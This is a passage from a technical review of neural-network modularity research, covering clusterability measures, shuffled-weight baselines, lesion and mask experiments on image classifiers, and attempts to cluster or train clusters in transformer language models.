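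### Convolutional networks

The evidence from convolutional networks is weaker. Filan and colleagues found mostly negative results for small ones. They also tested VGG, a deeper network with many layers of small filters, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The VGG networks were clearly more clusterable than their shuffled copies only when training included both dropout and pruning.

The way the graph represents filters may account for part of the difference from fully connected networks. An edge between two channels disappears only if pruning removes every weight in the filter slice that links them. If pruning removes 90 per cent of the weights at random, a slice of nine weights loses all of them with probability 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, so the graph keeps 61 per cent of its edges. The graph of a fully connected network pruned to the same degree keeps 10 per cent. Summing nine absolute values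 also evens out the differences between edges. Real pruning is not random, but the calculation shows that a very sparse convolutional network can have a dense weight graph.

For the large ImageNet models, the study gives these n-cuts for VGG-16 and for ResNet-50, a much deeper network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers:

| Model | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Weight crossing boundaries | Same, shuffled copies |
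|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |

ResNet-50 has a much lower n-cut than VGG-16, but its shuffled copies score almost as low. The learned arrangement of the weights reduces the crossing share by only half a percentage point in ResNet-50, compared with 3.4 points in VGG-16. ResNet-50's lower absolute n-cut is therefore not good evidence that it is much more modular than VGG-16.

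A low n-cut can result from depth alone. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and ResNet-50 has 49 in its main path. If we cut a chain of 49 equally wide layers, with all weights identical, into 12 stretches of about four consecutive layers, most of the weight lies inside the stretches and the n-cut is about 2.7, even though the weights contain no pattern.

The same approach fails for a chain of 13 layers, because cutting it into 12 stretches would leave nearly every layer in its own cluster, with no edges inside. A better partition cuts the chain into six stretches of two or three layers and splits each stretch lengthwise into equal halves. Its n-cut is about 8.5, still well below 11. These figures are only a rough guide, because real networks have layers of different widths and ResNet-50 also has shortcuts. But as in the measurements, the deeper network has a much lower n-cut than the shallower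 one.

Shuffling weights within layers cannot change the n-cut of a partition into whole layers, because the total weight between any two layers stays the same. If the best clusters in a deep network consist mainly of whole layers, the trained network and its shuffled copies will have nearly equal n-cuts even if there is some weaker grouping within the layers. The nearly equal n-cuts for ResNet-50 are therefore weak evidence that it contains no such grouping, but they do mean that its low n-cut is not evidence of learned modules.

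Layers cause difficulties for other clustering methods too. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), used the Louvain method as a baseline. The resulting partitions spanned too few layers to follow the flow of information through the network. The study attributes this partly to connections running only between adjacent layers, and partly to the large number of connections from each input.

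*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same group as the Filan study, describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". The n-cuts above support a more modest description. VGG-16 is detectably more clusterable than chance, but about two thirds of its edge weight crosses cluster boundaries. ResNet-50 keeps about two thirds of its edge weight inside clusters, but its shuffled copies keep about the same share.

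### Is the shuffled network a fair comparison?

Filan and colleagues found that when networks were trained with an L1 or L2 penalty on the weights, their shuffled copies could be far more clusterable than the networks themselves. This is a weakness in the comparison, because relative clusterability, taken literally, would mean that training had made these networks less modular than chance, even where their absolute clusterability was high.

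A likely reason is that training concentrates the remaining weight on a few neurons. Suppose a layer has only ten non-negligible weights, all leading into the same neuron. Any division of this star into two clusters separates at least one outer neuron from its only neighbour, so the lowest possible n-cut is about 1.05. If shuffling moves the ten weights to ten separate pairs of neurons, the n-cut falls to 0, a perfect score, because no connections join the pairs, which also means that the pairs could not work together.

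Small fragments can also distort the n-cut of a trained network. Because every cluster counts equally, a pair of neurons connected only to each other contributes a term of 0, just as a large, perfectly isolated module would. A network whose clusters are unrelated to its edges has an n-cut of 11 at k = 12. If it contains one such pair, the algorithm can give the pair its own cluster and divide the rest into 11 clusters, for an n-cut of 10. Dividing by 12 gives an estimate that 83 per cent of the weight crosses cluster boundaries, but the true share is still about 91 per cent.

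That change of 1 is larger than either difference measured on MNIST. Fragments did not necessarily cause those differences, and the conversion to shares of weight is accurate if the clusters have similar volumes. But an n-cut is much easier to interpret alongside the clusters' volumes. Reporting the share of total weight that crosses cluster boundaries would also help, since a tiny fragment hardly affects it.

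Shuffling also removes differences between neurons in their total incoming and outgoing weight. This alone can make a trained network look clusterable, though the published measurements are not enough to determine how much it matters in practice.

One example is a small network with two inputs, four hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. The hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. All the weights are 0.316, so the four hidden neurons compute the same output. No division into two clusters has an n-cut below 1, the value expected by chance.

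With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. We can therefore rescale the first two hidden neurons so that their incoming weights are 1 and their outgoing weights are 0.1, and do the reverse for the other two. The first two are then strongly connected to the inputs, and the other two to the outputs. Putting each pair in a cluster with its strongly connected neighbours gives an n-cut of 0.18.

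Comparing the rescaled network with shuffled copies does not reveal that its apparent clusters are spurious. In one possible shuffled copy, the strong weights form a ring through all eight neurons, and the best two-way n-cut is 0.59. The rescaled network looks far more clusterable than this copy, although its hidden neurons still all do the same job. The chance model behind Q does not correct for this either. It preserves each neuron's total weight, but all eight neurons have the same total, so Q is 0.41.

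A stricter comparison would rearrange the weights within each layer while preserving every neuron's total incoming and total outgoing weight. In the example, only the network's original arrangement meets these conditions, so the apparent effect disappears. A large trained network would usually have many rearrangements that approximately meet them, and comparing the network with these would show how much of its relative clusterability comes from grouping.

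Ordinary training is unlikely to produce an imbalance as extreme as the one in the example. An L2 penalty, for instance, discourages imbalance because, for a given function, the penalty is smallest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. But the differences found in real networks are small, so even a moderate imbalance could matter.

The weight graph ignores biases, so even a perfect chance model would leave out part of what determines a network's behaviour. A neuron with a large negative bias may never activate on any real image. Its weights then have no effect on the output, yet they count towards the n-cut as much as those of a neuron that is always active.

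### Later tests

No study published up to 2026 appears to have repeated these measurements with the same kinds of network, the same n-cut and the same shuffled copies. Filan's dissertation restates the original conclusion that trained networks are often more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Both the dissertation and the paper by Casper and colleagues come from the original group, so neither is an independent replication.

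The effect of dropout is the finding that independent work comes closest to confirming. Lange and colleagues also found it, using measures of what neurons do. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of the n-cut, though duplicated neurons could explain both results.

The closest later test of the weights themselves, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It adapted the spectral method to single layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. With two clusters, only about 60 per cent of the squared weight lay inside clusters, which the paper compares with the 50 per cent expected by chance, and it calls the clusters "highly enmeshed". The 50 per cent baseline is too low, because an algorithm that searches for a good partition would normally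 exceed it on random weights too.

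## Testing whether clusters of neurons do separate jobs

An n-cut describes how a network's weights are arranged, but finding out what the clusters do takes separate experiments. Even very well separated groups of neurons can fail to divide the work. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built recurrent networks from two halves of 100 neurons each. Every neuron connected to all the others in its half, and each half received its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each half only needed to send the other its digit's parity, which takes one bit, so each could have specialized in recognizing its own digit.

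Béna and Goodman controlled p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed. For this design,

Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when all the connections exist and approaches 0.5 when none do. They measured specialization in three ways. They retrained the output of each half, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to see how well it could name either digit. They looked for the weights needed to recognize each digit and counted how many lay in each half. They also checked whether a half's activity stayed the same when only the other half's digit changed.

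At a Q of 0.35, the halves showed little or no specialization. Two of the three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections between the halves existed. At a Q of 0.35, 85 per cent of all connections lie inside the halves. This makes the halves far more separate than the clusters in the pruned MNIST classifiers, where at least 70 per cent of the edge weight crosses cluster boundaries. But about 1,800 connections still run in each direction between the halves, probably enough for each half to pass on much more than one bit about its digit.

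Factors other than wiring also affect specialization. Béna and Goodman (2025) later studied similar networks in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. They found that specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources.

### Subclusters and random groups

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested clusters in ordinary image classifiers. They trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks on MNIST, and VGG networks on CIFAR-10, five of each kind. They also used one pretrained ImageNet model each of VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18.

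They built two graphs for each network. One was the weight graph of Filan and colleagues. The other linked neurons with edges weighted by the squared Spearman correlation between their activations, which is high if one activation consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the other rises. They applied spectral clustering to each graph in two ways, to the whole network and to each layer together with its neighbours. This gave four partitions per network, with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the ImageNet models. On the CIFAR-10 networks, 8 or 12 clusters gave broadly similar results.

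Hod and colleagues then split every cluster by layer into subclusters, because different layers tend to represent different things. They compared each subcluster with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, leaving out subclusters that consisted of one neuron or a whole layer.

Splitting the clusters by layer makes the comparison fair, but a cluster that spans four layers becomes four subclusters, and the experiment doesn't test whether the four work together. A subcluster also has no internal edges in the weight graph. The results can therefore support the claim that the algorithm grouped neurons sensibly within each layer, but not the stronger claim that a cluster with a low n-cut works as a unit.

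### Importance and coherence

Nobody could inspect thousands of subclusters by hand, so Hod and colleagues looked for measurable signs of specialization. They reasoned that in an ideal modular network, every sub-task is necessary and is performed by only one group of neurons, which does nothing else. Removing such a group should harm the network, a property they called importance, and its neurons should respond to related inputs, which they called coherence.

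A lesion test measured a subcluster's importance by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero and recording how far the network's accuracy on test images fell.

One of the three measures of coherence is the class range, the difference between the largest and smallest falls in accuracy across classes after the lesion. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points on images of the digit 3 and by 2 to 10 points on the other digits, the class range is 18 points, which suggests that the subcluster is especially important for recognizing 3s.

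The other two measures use an artificial image. An optimizer adjusts the image's pixels to maximize the sum of the absolute activations of the subcluster's neurons, taken before the ReLU function. The resulting sum is the visualization score. A high score means one image can strongly affect the whole group, as it should if the neurons respond to related features. Hod and colleagues also showed the image to the network and measured the entropy of the network's output. Low entropy means the network confidently assigns the image to a few classes, which suggests the subcluster is associated with those classes.

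A group of neurons can do well on the visualization score without sharing a feature, because neurons with large incoming weights have large activations on almost any image. The random groups don't control for this, since they match each subcluster in layer and number of neurons but not in the size of the neurons' weights.

### The Fisher statistic and the effect measure

Hod and colleagues summarized the comparisons in two ways. For the Fisher statistic, they ranked each subcluster among its 19 random groups, so that rank 1 is the most important or coherent of the 20. They turned the rank r into a number between 0 and 1, p = (r − 0.5)/20, and averaged over all n subclusters in the network:

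Fisher statistic = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

A subcluster in first place contributes 3.69, and one in last place contributes 0.03. If all 20 ranks are equally common, as expected by chance, the average contribution is 0.98. Because the logarithm gives first places so much weight, the statistic can be high even if most subclusters rank poorly.

The effect measure takes account of size. If a lesion of a subcluster lowers accuracy by x, and lesions of its random groups lower it by μ on average, the subcluster contributes

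2x/(x + μ)

which is 1 when x and μ are equal and can never exceed 2. An average of 1.05 corresponds to roughly 10 per cent more damage than random groups cause.

The Fisher statistic and the effect measure can disagree. Suppose that 40 per cent of a network's subclusters do twice as much damage as their random groups and rank first, while the other 60 per cent do a quarter as much and rank last. The Fisher statistic is 1.49, well above chance, but the effect measure is 0.77. The partition contains some unusually important groups, but most are less important than random groups.

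However, an effect measure slightly below 1 is weak evidence that subclusters matter less than random groups, because uneven damage across subclusters lowers the measure by itself. A subcluster that does twice as much damage as a random group contributes 1.33, and one that does none contributes 0. Their average is 0.67, even though together they do as much damage as two random groups.

### Some clusters matter, but rarely for one class

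The table gives the importance results when Hod and colleagues clustered the whole network at once. They did not run lesion tests on VGG-19.

| Network | Fisher statistic, weights | Effect measure, weights | Fisher statistic, activations | Effect measure, activations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
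| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.89 | 1.13 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

All ten Fisher statistics are significantly above chance, as are 19 of 20 when the partitions made layer by layer are included. The effect measure exceeds 1 in only seven of the 20 cases, and by more than two standard errors in five. Four of those five are from VGG-16. Its weight-based subclusters did roughly 50 per cent more damage than random groups, the clearest sign in the study that typical subclusters matter. ResNet18 had an effect measure of 0.926 with a standard error of 0.045, so its typical subcluster was probably no more important than a random group.

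The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 resemble the invented example, with a high Fisher statistic and a very low effect measure. This may be because the algorithm sorts neurons by how much the network uses them. If it puts heavily used neurons in some subclusters and nearly idle ones in others, the first kind will score higher than random groups and the second kind lower, even if neither has a function of its own. Random groups matched for their neurons' total weight would help test this, but the study did not include them.

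The evidence for coherence depended on the measure. The visualization score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases, and four of the five exceptions were in small convolutional networks. The class range was significant in only two of 20 cases, both in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, and its effect measure was below 1 in all 20. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistics for class range were between 0.49 and 0.70, so removing a subcluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing random neurons did. Output entropy was significant in at most four of 20 cases.

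Hod and colleagues conclude that the subclusters respond to shared features of the image without belonging to particular classes. This is plausible, since a curve or a texture can occur in many classes. But the conclusion relies mainly on the visualization score, which the size of the neurons' weights can influence. The lesion tests show that some subclusters matter to the network, but give almost no evidence that different subclusters matter for different classes.

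As an illustration, Hod and colleagues also trained networks on a task with an obvious division of labour, in which each image shows two narrow digits side by side and the label is the last digit of their sum. Nearly all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons did so less. However, the weight graph of a fully connected network includes the input pixels, so neurons with strong weights to the left-hand pixels are likely to end up in the same cluster. The clusters reflect where their input comes from, which is only a first step towards having separate functions.

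### Weights, activations and redundant neurons

Clusters from weights did about as well as clusters from activations, which Hod and colleagues had not expected. A weight graph requires no images, so an analyst could look for candidate groups without running the network. The one large exception was visualization scores on CIFAR-10, where the activation-based partitions had Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based ones. That advantage comes partly from the clustering method itself, because neurons whose activations rise and fall together are easy to excite with a single image.

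Redundant neurons could also explain some of the results. Suppose a layer has four copies of one feature detector and four copies of another. Removing all four copies of one detector removes that feature from the network, while removing four neurons at random usually leaves some copies of each. An algorithm that groups copies together will therefore find important and coherent subclusters, even though each subcluster does only what a single neuron could do.

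Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that redundancy is not the whole explanation. First, activation-based clustering should be better at finding copies, yet its subclusters were not reliably more important. Second, they trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should leave fewer copies, and the effect measures for importance rose to between 0.99 and 1.05. But the Fisher statistics for the weight-based partitions fell in these networks, from 1.50 to 1.27 for the whole network and from 1.15 to 0.94 layer by layer. Those for the activation-based partitions rose. The weight-based results may therefore be partly due to redundancy. The study's figures for the visualization measures in these networks cannot be used to test this, because they are identical to the lesion figures, apparently through a copying error.

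Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen networks for subclusters that deserve closer study. It does not identify what a subcluster computes or how it relates to the others. They also concede that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a function that people can understand. Casper and colleagues make a stronger claim in their workshop paper, calling image classifiers "often" locally specialized. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research that covers this approach, judged that methods for partitioning trained networks had achieved "very limited success".

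### Starting from a function instead of a graph

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a function first and then searched for the weights that perform it, instead of partitioning a graph. They argued that clustering neurons can miss functional modules because two computations can use different weights but pass through the same neuron, which merely carries their signals.

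Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on a complete task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a function that is part of the task, and give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Train these probabilities on examples of the chosen function, with a penalty for keeping weights. At each step a weight is either kept unchanged or removed, so the training cannot adjust its size.
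4. Keep the weights whose final probability exceeds one half. This set, called a mask, is the module for the chosen function.

They then inverted the mask, removing the module and keeping everything else. If the module serves only the chosen function, the network should lose that function and keep the others.

One task was to add or multiply two numbers, modulo 100, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. This tested whether a network uses separate weights for different functions. In the other task, the network had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, with different input and output neurons for each. An economical network would send both pairs of numbers through the same adder. Csordás and colleagues tested fully connected networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network:

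| Task | Network | Module removed | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Add or multiply | Fully connected | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | Fully connected | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Two sums | Fully connected | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Two sums | LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |

Addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialized. When the task was to add two separate pairs of numbers, the two additions shared very few weights. The networks had learned addition twice, and removing the weights for one addition left the other almost intact. To check that their method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its hidden layers received both pairs of numbers in the same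 form. The masks for the two additions then overlapped almost completely.

Csordás and colleagues also found little reuse of weights when a network learned a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Only the first layer needed to change, but the tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights until the network ran out of free ones. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the same weights must both transform information and route it to the right place.

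Csordás and colleagues found related results on SCAN, a language dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then made masks using only some of those kinds. The masked networks failed on many of the remaining combinations, although the same rules governed them. Evidently the networks relied on weights specific to certain combinations as well as on general rules.

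### What the masks imply for clusters

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. This is a problem for inferring functions from a weight graph. A network that computes two sums would probably divide into two clusters with a low n-cut, and lesion tests would confirm that each serves a different output. But both clusters would do the same kind of job, which only comparing their computations would reveal. Addition and multiplication are different jobs, but they might end up in one cluster because they share inputs and outputs.

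The masks also revealed class-specific structure that the clusters lacked. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, which removed the weights needed only for that class. Performance on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in a 110-layer ResNet, while performance on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the simple network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which often appear against a similar blue background. The effect was weaker in networks trained without dropout.

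The two studies used different networks, and a mask trained to omit a class is much more likely to find class-specific weights than a clustering algorithm that does not use the labels. Still, the near absence of class-specific subclusters does not rule out class-specific parts, which may consist of weights scattered over neurons that many classes share.

A researcher has to name a function before training a mask for it, so the method cannot discover unexpected functions. Other weights may also be able to do the same job as those in the mask. Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer module for one sum from networks that computed two, and restored all the input and output weights. The networks still computed both sums with about 90 per cent accuracy, so their hidden layers evidently contained other subnetworks that could compute that sum. In another of their tests, though, two masks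 trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes shared 93 per cent of the weights included in either.

*Break It Down* (2023) combined masks with lesion tests on tasks made up of two simpler subroutines. Some combinations of network and task gave clear evidence of a separate subnetwork for each subroutine. In one case, though, only one subroutine had a distinct subnetwork. A small subnetwork handled whether objects were touching, while the subroutine concerning their number was spread more widely through the network.

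### Lesion tests in 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have repeated Hod and colleagues' tests on the same kinds of clusters, but several have applied stricter versions to other groups. Saha and colleagues require a double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which one lesion harms only the first of two functions and another harms only the second. This is closer to the meaning of "separate jobs" than a fall in overall accuracy.

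They also tried to separate a picture's content from its artistic style in an image model, Swin-Base. They divided the model's representation into a content part and a style part and, instead of using lesions, checked which images had similar representations in each part. When both parts had to consist of whole neurons, the style part was only 1.1 times as good as the content part at finding images in the same style. With weighted combinations of neurons, it was 16 times as good. As in their recurrent networks with tanh neurons, a partition of whole neurons would miss this separation.

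In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested clusters of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Xu grouped heads that often focused strongly on the same inputs, switched off one group at a time and compared the damage with that from switching off five random groups of the same size. Four groups in two models of conventional design passed, one of them weakly. In the clearest case, switching off ten heads cut next-word prediction accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent. Xu used known types of heads to help choose which clusters to test, so the results do not show how often an arbitrary cluster would pass.

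A fifth group of heads came from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. The heads' shared activity was a stronger signal than in any of ten random divisions of the data. Yet switching off the group improved the model's predictions, by more than switching off random heads did, so beating a chance model did not guarantee a useful function. Xu points out that heads can be active together because they share an input, or because they add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels.

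Lesions can also understate the contribution of individual neurons. Shilov and colleagues examined a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average, from a starting value of 0.57. When the researchers instead kept these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important for more than 20 per cent of texts, and removed the other 86,006 in the same layers, the probability changed by only 0.08. When they removed just one of the six, the others compensated almost completely. A cluster that contains near-copies may therefore still have a specific job.

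The most direct evidence that clusters do separate jobs is that switching off different clusters causes different, predictable errors. *ADAG* (2026) describes automatically labelled clusters of neurons involved in one answer of a language model. The model answered Austin with a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the cluster labelled as relating to capital cities changed the answer to Texas. Switching off the one labelled as relating to Dallas and Texas lowered Austin's probability to 52.7 per cent and raised Oklahoma's to 22.1 per cent. Most of the other clusters had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone.

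## Clusters in transformers and language models

In the image classifiers discussed so far, each layer passes its results mainly to the next one, so a weight graph mostly needs edges between adjacent layers. Language models use transformers, in which every layer can directly affect every later layer. Researchers therefore have to decide what the nodes and edges should be before testing whether a language model divides into clusters.

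### Why one graph is hard to define

A transformer breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, each list has 768 numbers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, several heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part handles each token separately. Its input matrix converts the token's list into the activations of a few thousand neurons, and its output matrix converts those activations back into a list of the original length.

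Both parts add their results to the token's list instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every head and neuron reads from it and writes to it, so a neuron in the last layer receives the sum of everything earlier layers wrote.

If each of the 768 numbers were a node in the weight graph, nearly every head and neuron would connect to the same nodes. The edges could also be misleading. Suppose one neuron adds equal amounts to the first two numbers, and a later neuron responds to the difference between them. The two additions cancel, so the first neuron has no direct effect on the second, yet the graph would contain two strong paths between the two neurons.

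The stream's coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Rotating them and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match doesn't change the model's output, apart from some details of how the model rescales the stream. Suppose two numbers in the stream each feed their own neuron with a weight of 1, and there are no other weights. The weight matrix then has two separate clusters. After a 45-degree rotation, all four weights have a size of 0.71 and the clusters are gone, although the neurons respond exactly as before.

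Many studies cluster one weight matrix at a time to avoid defining a graph for the whole network. If the matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, the result still depends on the coordinates used for the stream.

### Clustering a single matrix

The main study of this kind is the one by Golechha and colleagues, which covers transformers as well as the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier. They divide a matrix's inputs into k clusters and its outputs into k clusters, and match each input cluster with an output cluster. Their clusterability measure is the share of squared weight inside matched clusters:

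C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in matched clusters) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

C is 1 if no weights run between clusters. If the clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights, C is about 1/k. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more. In the two-stream network from the first section, the weights are 1 within a stream and 0.1 between streams, so 91 per cent of the absolute weight between two layers lies inside the streams, but C is 0.99. A network can therefore have many small connections between clusters even when C is close to 1.

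To find clusters, Golechha and colleagues use a two-sided version of spectral clustering:

1. Divide each weight by the square root of its row total and the square root of its column total, so that neurons with large weights do not dominate.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into simple patterns, each with one list of numbers for the inputs and one for the outputs. Keep the k strongest patterns.
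3. Use these lists as coordinates, and group the inputs and the outputs with k-means.

In the two-stream example, the second pattern separates the streams because it is positive on one and negative on the other, for both inputs and outputs. Golechha and colleagues also tried replacing the weights with a measure of how similarly training updates them, assuming that weights which change together belong to the same circuit. This helped slightly, but the clusters remained strongly connected to each other.

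For the CIFAR-10 network, C was about 0.6 with two clusters and fell as the number of clusters increased. C followed much the same pattern in Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. The last column of the table shows C after further training that rewarded separate clusters.

| Clusters (k) | Chance (1/k) | C in Pythia-70m | C after training for clusters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
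| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

With four or more clusters, the original model's C is within about one percentage point of chance (1/k), and three of the four values are below it. An algorithm that searches for good clusters should beat 1/k even on random weights. The problem may be how input clusters are matched to output clusters. The published algorithm groups inputs and outputs in two separate k-means runs and includes no matching step. If the matching is arbitrary, every weight has a 1/k chance of counting as inside, so C averages 1/k however good the clusters are. Running k-means once on the inputs and outputs together would match them automatically.

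The values for two clusters are above chance, but not by enough to show that training created any structure. A layer with normally distributed random weights can also score above chance. If such a layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs, like the one clustered in the CIFAR-10 network, and its inputs are split in half at random, C averages about 0.57 when each output is assigned to the half from which it receives more squared weight. A proper search would raise C further.

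This effect is smaller in wide layers. With 512 inputs, as in Pythia-70m, the same procedure gives only about 0.52. But clusters of unequal size also raise C. If one of two clusters contains 72 per cent of both the inputs and the outputs, C is 0.60 even when all the weights are identical. The measurements are evidence that these matrices have no sharp division into a few clusters, but they cannot rule out weak or fine-grained structure, especially if the matching was arbitrary.

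### Training for separate clusters

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to have clusters, using one of several penalties of this kind (see the next section). They subtracted λC from the usual prediction error, so training lowers the total by improving predictions and by moving weight inside the clusters. The factor λ sets the trade-off between these two goals, and they report that results were stable across a range of λ values.

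The researchers chose the clusters themselves, usually four equal blocks of consecutive neurons. Starting from clusters found by the spectral algorithm made C slightly higher at first, but the advantage disappeared during training. A high C after this training therefore shows that a network can work with separate blocks, not that it had a natural division for the algorithm to find.

Training raised C easily. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a C of 0.99 for small image classifiers that performed about as well as the originals. Pythia-70m reached the values in the table after two passes through its training data.

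The later study also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The model solved the task completely, and all its matrices became fully clusterable. It represented the numbers with sine and cosine waves, much as ordinary transformers trained on this task do. Golechha and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the same algorithm. If so, the penalty changed the model's wiring without changing its algorithm.

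They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and applied the penalty to the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers. They also measured how far C could rise in each layer before predictions worsened. In the latest version of the study, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma-1B on chemistry questions, and the model with separate clusters performed worse than the ordinary one. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) argues that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy and that the resulting modules do not develop meaningful roles.

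### A reversed conclusion about specialization

The 2024 paper reported that the trained clusters learned separate circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. A February 2025 version of the later study repeated that Golechha and colleagues had found specialized clusters. The latest version concludes that the clusters are no more specialized than those in ordinary models.

Golechha and colleagues got their evidence from two kinds of lesion test. They switched off a single cluster to see whether the network needed it, and switched off all the others to see whether that cluster was enough. In a CIFAR-10 network trained to form clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and others were important for other classes.

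The latest version adds the same tests on a network trained without the penalty, where clusters also specialized in particular classes. Different lesions harmed different classes, but the penalty had not caused this specialization. With 16 neurons in a cluster and only ten classes, almost any group of neurons is likely to matter more for some classes than for others. In Gemma-1B, clusters hardly specialized in categories of chemistry problems, with or without the penalty. Golechha and colleagues suggest that specialization may depend on whether a model stores the relevant features in particular places.

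The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. In the February version, Golechha and colleagues reported that one or two of the four clusters could handle most examples in the model trained for clusters, while many examples in the ordinary model needed three or four. According to an appendix to the latest version, they kept one cluster on at a time and counted how many of the four failed to produce the right prediction alone. A count of one therefore means that each of the other three succeeded alone, so those three are interchangeable for that example rather than specialized.

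The latest version is inconsistent about this. According to its appendices, all four clusters, each tested alone, failed on about 30 per cent of examples in the ordinary model but only about 1 per cent in the model trained for clusters. According to its introduction, the clusters in both models typically cannot handle an example alone. Neither account supports specialization. The test is also lenient in a transformer, because the attention heads and the residual stream keep working while the clusters are off and may be enough for an easy prediction.

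The second finding, that separate clusters lead to smaller circuits, remained in the revised paper. For each class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections one after another as long as the network could still recognize that class, then measured the share of parameters left. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network needed an average of 61 per cent more parameters than the one trained for clusters, with a range of 33 to 90 per cent across the ten classes. On MNIST, the excess ranged from 8 to 68 per cent. They ran this test only on simple models because removing connections one by one is slow.

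Smaller circuits are easier to trace by hand, but the penalty may produce them almost automatically. The clustered layer in the CIFAR-10 network has 4,096 weights, of which 3,072 run between the four clusters. Training pushes those 3,072 towards zero, so the pruning procedure can remove them with little effect on performance. Comparing this network with one that an ordinary L1 penalty had made equally sparse would show whether the clusters contribute anything beyond sparsity.

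Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why dividing a layer into separate clusters reduces the number of features it can represent. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If it doubled with every eight neurons, for example, a layer of 64 neurons could hold 256 directions, while four separate groups of 16 could hold only 4 each, or 16 in all. This reduction would be a serious limitation for a model that has to represent many features, which may be one reason why ordinary training does not separate neurons into clusters.

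### Feed-forward neurons as experts

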